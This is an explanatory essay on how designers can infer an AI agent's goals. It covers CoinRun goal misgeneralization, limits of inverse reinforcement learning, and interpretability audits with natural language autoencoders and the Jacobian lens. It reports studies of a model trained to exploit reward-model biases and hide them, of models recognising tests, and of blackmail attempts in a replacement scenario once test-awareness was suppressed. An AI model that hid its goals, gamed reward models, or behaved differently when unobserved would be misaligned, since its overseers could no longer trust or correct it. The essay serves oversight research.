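$$\frac{P(\text{end}\mid\text{run})}{P(\text{coin}\mid\text{run})}=\frac{P(\text{end})}{P(\text{coin})}\times\frac{P(\text{run}\mid\text{end})}{P(\text{run}\mid\text{coin})}$$

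In a training level, the agent would run to the right under either goal, so the last fraction is 1. Each successful run therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and a designer who starts at 50:50 is still at 50:50 after watching a thousand of them.

Now the designer starts the agent in the middle of a level with the coin on its left. Suppose that, whichever goal it has, the agent goes the wrong way 5% of the time. Then the probability that it runs to the right is 95% if its goal is "end" and 5% if its goal is "coin". If it does run to the right, the odds become 19 to 1 in favor of "end", a probability of 95%, and the designer has learned more about the goal from this run than from the previous thousand.

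Even a test that moves the coin can be fairly weak, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, and the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

If an agent that wanted the coin would get it 95% of the time, each success in such a level would multiply the odds in favour of "coin" by only 0.95/0.555, or about 1.7. It would take six successes in a row to match the evidence from one run towards a coin on the left. A failure would be more informative, multiplying the odds in favour of "end" by about 9.

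The equal starting odds were also a choice. A designer might start at 4 to 1 in favour of the coin, because reaching the coin earned the reward. The run to the right would then put the probability of "end" at 83%, and a second one would raise it to about 99%. Langosco and colleagues give reasons to start with lower odds on the coin. They expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. The calculation also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which may be false of a model that can recognise a test.

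### Goals that nobody listed

After the run to the right, the 95% is shared by all the goals that predicted it, including "get to the right-hand end". The agent might also have been heading for the tall wall that always stood beside the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it reached it, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

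Another part of the same system, the "critic", seemed to have a different goal. The critic estimates how many points to expect from the current position, and the "actor" chooses the moves and learns from those estimates. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. But in levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and the actor kept going.

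Someone watching the game sees only the actor's choices, because the critic doesn't control the character. If the agent went on learning, the critic's estimates would again help determine which moves the actor learned to make.

In another maze, the designers' own intention was unclear. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training reward was consistent with wanting either lines or yellow things, so whether the agent made a mistake depends on which of these the designers intended.

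### A different goal or a lack of skill?

A system that misses the coin may have a different goal, or it may just be bad at the game. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for its behavior. In the first, the system is an "agent" that heads for some goal, with occasional random moves. In the second, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule, picking each move from what is directly in front of it. The better explanation is the one that makes the observed path more probable.

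They tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, in which any accessible square could be the goal. The method rated a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location as 99.99% likely to belong to an agent. It gave a probability of 7% for a path that wandered at random but followed the old route if it crossed it. The researchers had generated the paths to fit these descriptions, so the method has passed only an easy test. They say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

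*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check. It scores each trained policy on the goal the researchers suspect it has, which they never used in training. If a policy does badly on the intended goal but well on the suspected one, lack of skill can't be the main reason it fails.

In one of its tests, a mouse in a game earns points by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The test levels have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys has probably put too much weight on collecting keys. The paper's results suggest that its policies kept enough skill to pursue the wrong goal. In an earlier version of this game, Langosco and colleagues saw an agent spend the rest of some rounds trying to collect the key icons at the top of the screen, which showed how many keys it already had.

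Language models can be drawn to keys without any training on such a game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put a language-model agent in small grid worlds and told it to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and got through every time. But useless keys also influenced its behaviour. One world had two equally short paths to the goal, one with a key that opened nothing, so the researchers could test for a preference that wouldn't show up in the success rate. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

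As with the moved basket, what a robot arm reaches for helps to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) records, for each instruction given to a vision-language-action model, which of several objects or positions the arm went for and whether it completed the movement there. It counts separately the trials in which the arm stayed idle or had no clear target. In one trial the arm successfully grasped a can of Coke when it was supposed to get something else. Unlike staying idle, this looks like skilled pursuit of the wrong goal.

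A robot can also respond to both its instruction and its camera without looking for the object it was told to get. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies in which the instruction triggers a familiar path or location from the demonstrations, and vision only adjusts the details of the movement. Such a policy will pass a test that checks only whether changing the words or the picture changes the movement. The paper adds that strengthening the instruction's influence may not help the arm reach its target, because it can also strengthen the reliance on familiar paths and locations.

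Greater skill doesn't prevent the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for two goals that call for the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour in some other one. An agent that is excellent at pursuing the unintended goal everywhere does perfectly in training, because the best behaviour for its own goal is also the best for the intended one. In the other situation, its skill at pursuing its own goal leads it to do very badly by the designer's standard. A training procedure that accepts any capable agent with a perfect record could produce this one, though the proof doesn't show how likely that is.

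### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of rewards that would make a given behaviour optimal, and noted that this set is usually large.

A corridor with three squares is enough to show this. An agent in the corridor always moves right, and stays put once it reaches the right-hand square. Several rewards make this the best it can do:

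| Reward in the left, middle and right squares | What the agent would be doing |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Seeking the right-hand square |
| −1, 0, 0 | Avoiding the left-hand square |
| 0, 0, 0 | Nothing in particular |

The last row works because an agent that gets zero everywhere can't do better by behaving differently. This reward fits every possible behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains the general condition that Ng and Russell proved. If the agent always takes action $a_1$, this is optimal exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies

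$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0$$

$R$ lists the reward in each state, $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the total future reward from each state if the agent keeps taking $a_1$. For the first reward in the table, with $\gamma = 0.9$, these totals are 8.1, 9 and 10 from left to right. The condition is met if no single departure from $a_1$ leads to a state with a higher total than $a_1$ would, and here a step to the left never does.

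Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the possible rewards, the one that makes the observed behaviour stand out most from the alternatives, and The Gradient adds that they also favoured small rewards. These rules of thumb give a definite answer but add no evidence about the agent. Whether the inferred reward is the true one matters a great deal for understanding what motivates the agent, though *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that it may not matter for imitating the agent.

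More observation of the same kind doesn't help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that several rewards can fit even an infinite amount of data equally well (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

Researchers can recover more if they assume that the agent is slightly random in a particular way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

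$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after that action, $V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is. The mistakes are useful here, because they show how much the agent prefers one action to another. If $\lambda$ is 1 and an agent in the corridor goes right 73% of the time, then going right is worth 1 more to it than going left.

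But $Q$ combines the immediate reward with everything that comes later, and the observer can't separate them by watching. The corridor has six unknown rewards, one for each action in each square. The observer learns only one independent probability per square, so three numbers remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this freedom as a "potential". If we assign any number $\Phi$ to each state, add $\gamma\Phi$ to the reward for entering that state and subtract $\Phi$ from the reward for leaving it, the robot will behave the same.

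Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment can remove this freedom. An observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching behaviour under the same reward in two environments that differ enough in where actions lead or in how much the future counts. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change what the agent does. This result supports the lesson of the coin, that varying the situation helps more than repeating it. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observers may not need to identify the reward completely. If the environments vary enough in a certain mathematical sense, what the observers recover will still apply in new ones.

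In these proofs, however, Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows exactly how the environment works and how random the agent is, and has watched long enough to know how often the agent takes each action in each state. They also assume that the reward is the same in both environments. For a robot that learned its goal, whether the goal stays the same across environments is part of what the designer is trying to find out.

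### Telling a goal from a mistake

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or bad at it in a known way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. The paper is about machines that try to infer human preferences, but its argument applies to robots as well. It divides an agent into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

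For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. When the soup arm puts the tin on the floor, it may want the tin in the basket and be bad at putting it there. It may equally want the tin on the floor and be good at that, or want it anywhere but the floor and get everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann give three combinations that reproduce any behaviour whatsoever:

| Reward | Planner |
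|---|---|
| Always zero | Behaves this way whatever the reward is |
| 1 for each thing the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each thing the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Moving the coin can't help with this problem. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, the agent's goal remains ambiguous even though the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state.

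Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the three pairs above, however silly they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any correct pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and turning the behaviour into one of the three pairs takes only a few more instructions. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a correct explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little to the program's length, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

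Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones is less rigorous, and they present it as a conjecture. A sensible explanation would have to specify how biased the agent is in each situation, which takes a lot of information. Their results also depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, which they can't define exactly. But they seem right in their main conclusion that an observer has to assume something about what rational behaviour looks like, because observation alone can't show this. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake.

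In CoinRun, an agent dodged enemies all the way to the end of the level but didn't collect a coin that was in an unusual place. Langosco and colleagues took the agent to be competent because it dodged the enemies, and concluded that its goal was wrong. This is reasonable, but they also mention that an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unusual place, even if it is good at dodging enemies. One could then say that the agent wants the coin and has a false belief about where coins are.

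*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) deals with this kind of ambiguity, where an agent's behaviour only partly determines both its reward and its model of the world. It derives guarantees about what the agent will do in particular new situations without first settling on a single explanation of its behaviour.

An assumption about rationality can also be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far an agent's behaviour may depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. In earlier experiments they cite, wrong assumptions led to large errors, which shrank as the assumptions improved.

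### If the description predicts, is that enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" makes some of these worries look less serious. Páez, in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, describes the stance as attributing to something the mental states that would be rational for it to have, given its behaviour, context and needs. Dennett also held, roughly, that if these attributions reliably predict what the thing does, there is no deeper fact about whether it really has those beliefs and desires.

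The intentional stance provides the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing. Someone who takes it won't say that the soup arm wants the opposite of what it does and always fails. No observation rules that description out, but it predicts nothing that a simpler one doesn't.

The CoinRun agent is a harder case because "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predicted its behaviour equally well until researchers moved the coin. If having a goal only meant that a description had predicted the agent's behaviour so far, the agent would have had both goals or neither, and would have acquired a definite one when the researchers changed the level. This is hard to believe, since the change didn't alter the agent's weights.

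Dennett's view is more plausible if it also counts predictions about situations that haven't happened yet. On this version, the agent had the goal of moving right all along, and the test revealed it. Similarly, the two-cue networks with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) already differed before anyone showed them an object with only the correct colour. But this version only explains what it means to have a goal. A designer who has seen only the training levels still can't tell which goal the agent has.

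Dennett's view is strongest when two descriptions of an agent predict the same behavior in every possible situation. We seem to lose little, for example, by ignoring the idea that an agent hates coins but is very bad at avoiding them. The idea could matter if engineers later improved the agent's planning without changing its goal, because an agent that hated coins would then start to avoid them. But a trained network may have no separate planner to improve.

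Some agents don't fit a simple description. Langosco and colleagues say their key-collecting agent learned to gather as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". That describes the behaviour fairly well but is less useful for predicting what the agent will do next.

Páez has further doubts about the intentional stance. He points out that Dennett himself calls the notion of rationality "flexible" and "slippery", and that people often predict each other by attributing irrational desires or well-known biases. Robots built with deep learning can also depart from any reasonable standard of rationality. A designer who assumes the robot is rational will therefore predict it best when it is working well, and may not foresee its stranger failures.

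### Robots that are easy to read

Designers and users may attribute goals to robots whether or not philosophers think they should, though Páez finds surprisingly little evidence that they do. When researchers ask people what a robot wants, the question itself may prompt them to attribute a goal to it. Brain-imaging studies have had conflicting results. In one, more humanlike robots produced more activity in regions linked to working out other people's intentions. In another, artificial agents didn't activate such regions, however human they looked.

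Páez is mainly concerned about engineers encouraging the habit of seeing robots as having beliefs and intentions. They can give a robot features that invite this view, hoping people will trust it, without showing anyone how it makes its decisions. He thinks this tends to hide the real causes of its behavior even further.

One of Páez's examples is "AI rationalization", a method by Ehsan and colleagues in which a system explains its action as if a human had performed it. The explanations come quickly and make sense to non-experts, but they aren't meant to represent how the system actually decided. Páez says they are, strictly speaking, false, and that users get them without a disclaimer.

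The same thing could happen without words. Suppose engineers program a soup robot's head to turn towards the basket just before the arm moves. People would naturally think the robot was checking where the basket was. But if a separate program controls the head, the head will turn just as reliably when the arm is going to a memorised spot. The movement is equally probable under both explanations, so it shouldn't change the odds of either, however convincing it looks.

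Páez doesn't rule out such features. A lonely person may benefit from a companion robot that seems to understand them, and may not care how it chooses its words. But the professionals responsible for that person's health need to know, and the robot's friendly manner doesn't help an engineer trying to fix it. He thinks no formula can determine the right balance, which depends on how useful the robot is, what harm it could do and who needs the explanation.

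Páez sees more promise in displays of a robot's internal state, and expects them to make it harder for people to think of the robot as having a humanlike mind. The pilot study with R5 gives some reason to doubt this, because people who saw the rover's plan understood the rover better and were also more inclined to say that it was thinking. Showing how a robot works may therefore conflict less with making it relatable than he fears, at least when someone has written its plan by hand.

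## Can the designer read the goal inside the network?

The same behaviour can fit many goals, so a designer may want to look for the goal itself in the network's activations. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from language models, and none of the experiments below involved a robot. Language models are easier to study this way because they already turn activations into words when they answer. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published two methods that use this ability. One produces sentences about a model's activations, and the other lists words that the activations make the model more likely to output.

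### From activations to sentences and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of one language model. One copy is the model they want to study, and its weights stay fixed. They adapt another copy, the verbaliser, to take in activations and write text, and a third, the reconstructor, to take in text and produce activations. Training then repeats four steps:

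1. The researchers run some text through the fixed model and record its activations $h$ in one layer, at one token (a word or piece of a word).
2. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs, $z$, about those activations.
3. The reconstructor reads only the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations.
4. A program measures the squared distance between the rebuilt activations and the original ones, and adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to make it smaller.

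The loss is the average of that distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-AR(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$AV$ is the verbaliser and $AR$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, and receives a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

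$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of the recorded activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if guessing the average gave an error of 0.5, an error of 0.15 would give a score of 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so a few paragraphs carried most of the variance but left out 20% to 40% of it.

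The loss doesn't reward readable English, so the verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text did become garbled while the score went up. The team therefore asked another Claude model to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage, and began by training both the verbaliser and the reconstructor on its summaries. They also added a penalty that helped keep the text readable. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

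The text could still describe something that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at one point in the prompt. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did, which is good evidence that the descriptions reflected something that affected its choice. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

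### Words the model might say later

The Jacobian lens produces single words instead of sentences and doesn't require training a second model. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, the researchers calculate how much each number in the final layer would change if one activation in an earlier layer rose slightly, both at the same position in the text and at every later one. Mathematicians call a table of such rates a Jacobian.

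In any single text, the rates depend on what the model happens to be doing with a concept. The researchers average them over many positions in 1,000 texts to find the general tendency:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the position of the activations and $t'$ is that position or a later one. To read the activations $h_\ell$ from a new text, they compute

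$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$J_\ell h_\ell$ estimates the activations' effect on the final layer, and "norm" rescales it. $W_U$ is the table the model uses to turn final-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax converts those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest numbers are the ones these activations generally make the model more likely to say, now or later.

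One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this hidden step, the researchers swap "spider" for "ant". Each word has its own direction in the activations, so they measure how much of each direction is present, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest unchanged. If the first activation stood for "spider" and the second for "ant", the swap would change (3, 0.2, 5) to (0.2, 3, 5). After the real swap, the model's answer changes from 8 to 6.

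The team tried such swaps on 50 prompts with a hidden step. The answer changed as intended in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and uses it to find the number of legs. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6".

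Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can express. Nobody designed the J-space; it emerged during training. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and the model can do a lot without it. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, though, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

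The language of the passage thus affected the model's behaviour in at least two ways, and changing the J-space altered only one of them. A goal could also affect behaviour in ways that changing the J-space would not alter. The researchers acknowledge that if training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, it might become automatic and bypass the J-space.

### An audit with a known answer

To test whether a tool can find a model's goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study by Marks and colleagues. The variant's hidden goal is to get high scores from reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, much as Robometer scored the arm's attempts to open a drawer.

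The model had acquired this motive in two stages. It first trained on documents about an invented academic paper, supposedly from a research group at Oxford, which claimed to list 52 biases that all reward models share. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others harmful, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

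The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and then submit a report. Depending on the version of the experiment, it could also use a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, or search the target's training data. The researchers trained both autoencoders on general text that did not mention the invented paper.

A report counted as a success if it showed that the target knew its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon. The auditor could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding training documents that described the biases, or finding activations that linked the target's behaviour to them. Noticing that the target put chocolate in every recipe was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two of the researchers had graded 22 by hand and adjusted its instructions until its grades agreed with theirs.

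Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and under 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of its activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders revealed a component for chocolate in recipes but not one for the motive for adding it.

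Natural language autoencoders also raised the success rate of auditors who could search all the training data. The autoencoders didn't help auditors who could search only the first-stage documents, because a search for "reward model" found the invented paper almost immediately. These auditors did better than those with all the data, who tended to look for the cause in the later training.

This is real progress on a difficult task, but more than 85% of the audits without training data still failed. If a company ran ten audits and they were independent, the chance of at least one success would be between 72% and 80%. Somebody would then have to pick the correct report out of the ten. The researchers could do that because they knew the answer, but designers wouldn't know the answer if the goal was one nobody had planned.

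Knowing the answer also helped them choose which layer to read. They picked one just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found a component for reward-model bias there. When they trained the autoencoder on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions often mentioned individual biases but never the reward models that explained them.

The source of the descriptions is uncertain too. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented paper. When it mentions the Oxford study, that information might come from its weights rather than from the activations at that moment. The auditor learns about the motive either way, and a company would probably build the verbaliser in the same way for a real audit.

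The Jacobian lens gave similar results on a model with the same hidden motive. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-ranked tokens even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the motive. But most of the other top tokens were ordinary, such as "AI", "chat" and "assistant". The researchers counted two words they already expected to find. A designer who didn't know the motive might not have noticed them without the comparison model.

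Comparing two versions of a model may therefore be a better way to look for an unplanned goal. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, worked with models trained to conceal a word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained model and had a verbaliser describe the difference, which recovered the word for most of the models. A company that updates its robots could in principle compare the old and new versions in this way, although a concealed word is much simpler than a goal.

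In another case, the researchers didn't know the answer beforehand. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote any of it, often before the user had given any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

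This resembles a designer's situation more closely than the audit does, and the training data independently confirmed the guess. But a person can look up faulty examples. If a robot arm learns to carry soup to a spot on the table, all of its demonstrations may be correct, with no faulty record to find.

### Does the model know that somebody is testing it?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, which can make its goals harder to infer from its behaviour. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without writing it down.

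In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It could have blackmailed him but didn't. In one transcript, the model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the verbaliser described the model's activations with the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbaliser describe the activations at each one. They counted the model as aware if another language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16% of cases in a test of whether it would do destructive things while programming, such as deleting important files, though it never stated a suspicion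 there. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations whose users had allowed Anthropic to train on them.

The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers also checked 50 real programming sessions and found apparent awareness in two, both of which were about designing evaluations.

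They point out that the model's true belief is unobservable, so no direct check on these rates is possible. Instead, they checked whether the measure changed as it should when they did things that ought to make the model more or less suspicious:

- They compared tests with real use, and the measure was generally higher on tests.
- They calculated how activations differed between a prompt stating that the model was in a test and a similar prompt without this statement. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
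- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from somebody who had just made a compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These checks are useful, but each has a weakness as evidence about belief. If researchers add a "test" direction to the activations, a good verbaliser should mention tests whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Rewriting a question also removes visible signs of an exam, and the verbaliser may have been describing only those signs. The researchers found it hard to write grading instructions that distinguished a reference to a test from a description of the task's format, although their grader agreed with human judgements on 97% of 186 descriptions.

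The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. Because one description out of 50 is enough to count, a rate of 26% could arise even if only about 0.6% of descriptions mentioned a test, assuming the mentions were independent. The researchers accept that the measure isn't calibrated and recommend it only for comparing conditions. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a very long response.

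An experiment with the Jacobian lens gives stronger evidence that evaluation awareness affects behaviour. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a similar blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The researchers removed the directions for these and related words, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", from the model's middle layers. The share of responses in which the model openly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, or about 7%.

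The model still refused in the other 167 runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test. But a designer who had seen only the 180 ordinary runs would have missed something important about its dispositions. Removing a word like "fake" might have interfered with other reasoning, so the 7% isn't a reliable estimate of how the model would act in a real office.

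### Enough to identify, but not to describe

Natural language autoencoders sometimes produce descriptions with false details. One description of a model writing a rhyme about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Anyone can catch this error by checking the text, but if a description wrongly includes a plan by the model to deceive somebody, there is nothing comparable to check it against.

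Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims in the descriptions remained common throughout training. Claims about the general theme of a passage were more often true than claims about names or quotations. A description might correctly refer to the records of a Korean dynasty but name the wrong chronicle. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more often true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and check them by other methods. They established these patterns only for claims about the input text, so the patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

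Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, not that it describes them truthfully. A library's shelf mark can lead a reader to exactly one book without describing its plot. A false summary could also identify the book if every book had a different false summary.

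Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, could use its descriptions to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple probes classified the same activations better than his verbaliser did. Chalnev concluded that the high retrieval rate mostly confirmed that the cycle worked, and did not show that the descriptions were good.

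One reply is to judge each claim separately, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does, instead of giving the whole text one score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a version of this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

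Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence that the descriptions contain real information. They gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, pieces of writing and asked it to identify the author's age group or native language, or the historical period. They then asked again, giving it only a verbaliser's descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in each text. For nearly every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not report when asked directly.

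Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims. In a short final phase of training, they used another model to reward claims it could verify from the text and penalise those it could show to be false. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Accuracy about a text is also easier to reward than accuracy about a thought, because only the text can be checked.

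Two of their other results support Šekrst and Geld. Reconstruction kept improving over 500 rounds of training, but after the first 100 the descriptions became less informative about some things, including how a model solved mathematics problems. The training favoured details that helped rebuild the activations, which were not always the details an auditor needed.

The second result concerns what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to check whether the mark had caused the error. Neither longer training nor any of their redesigns made the descriptions better at revealing whether it had. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues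 in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

This seriously limits a designer's search for a goal. To know whether the coin was the CoinRun agent's goal, a designer had to know what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else. The activations recorded in an ordinary level may not contain that information, however well a verbaliser describes them.

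### The right layer and the right word

A tool's findings also depend on which layer of the network researchers apply it to. The hidden motive in the audit showed up near the middle of the network but not two-thirds of the way through. Bazzani and Mossing tested six models with secret words and found that the words could be read more reliably from an early layer than from the layer the verbaliser was trained on. If a designer reads one layer and finds nothing suspicious, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network has no hidden goal.

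The obvious remedy is to read more layers. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. This made it better at finding the early-layer secret words and about as good or better at most other tasks. The Jacobian lens can produce a list for every layer, but the lists from the first third of the network are mostly unreadable. The researchers don't know whether the model has no concepts there that it could put into words or the lens fails to read them.

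The lens also has no entry for a concept that needs more than one token. A "prompt injection" is an attempt to manipulate a model through instructions hidden in what it reads. It appears in the lens as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to connect them. A goal with no common name might be spread over so many tokens that nobody would recognise it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that tries to identify such concepts. It completes candidate expressions from the source text and a clue to their first token, then derives a direction from each candidate and compares that direction with the model's activations.

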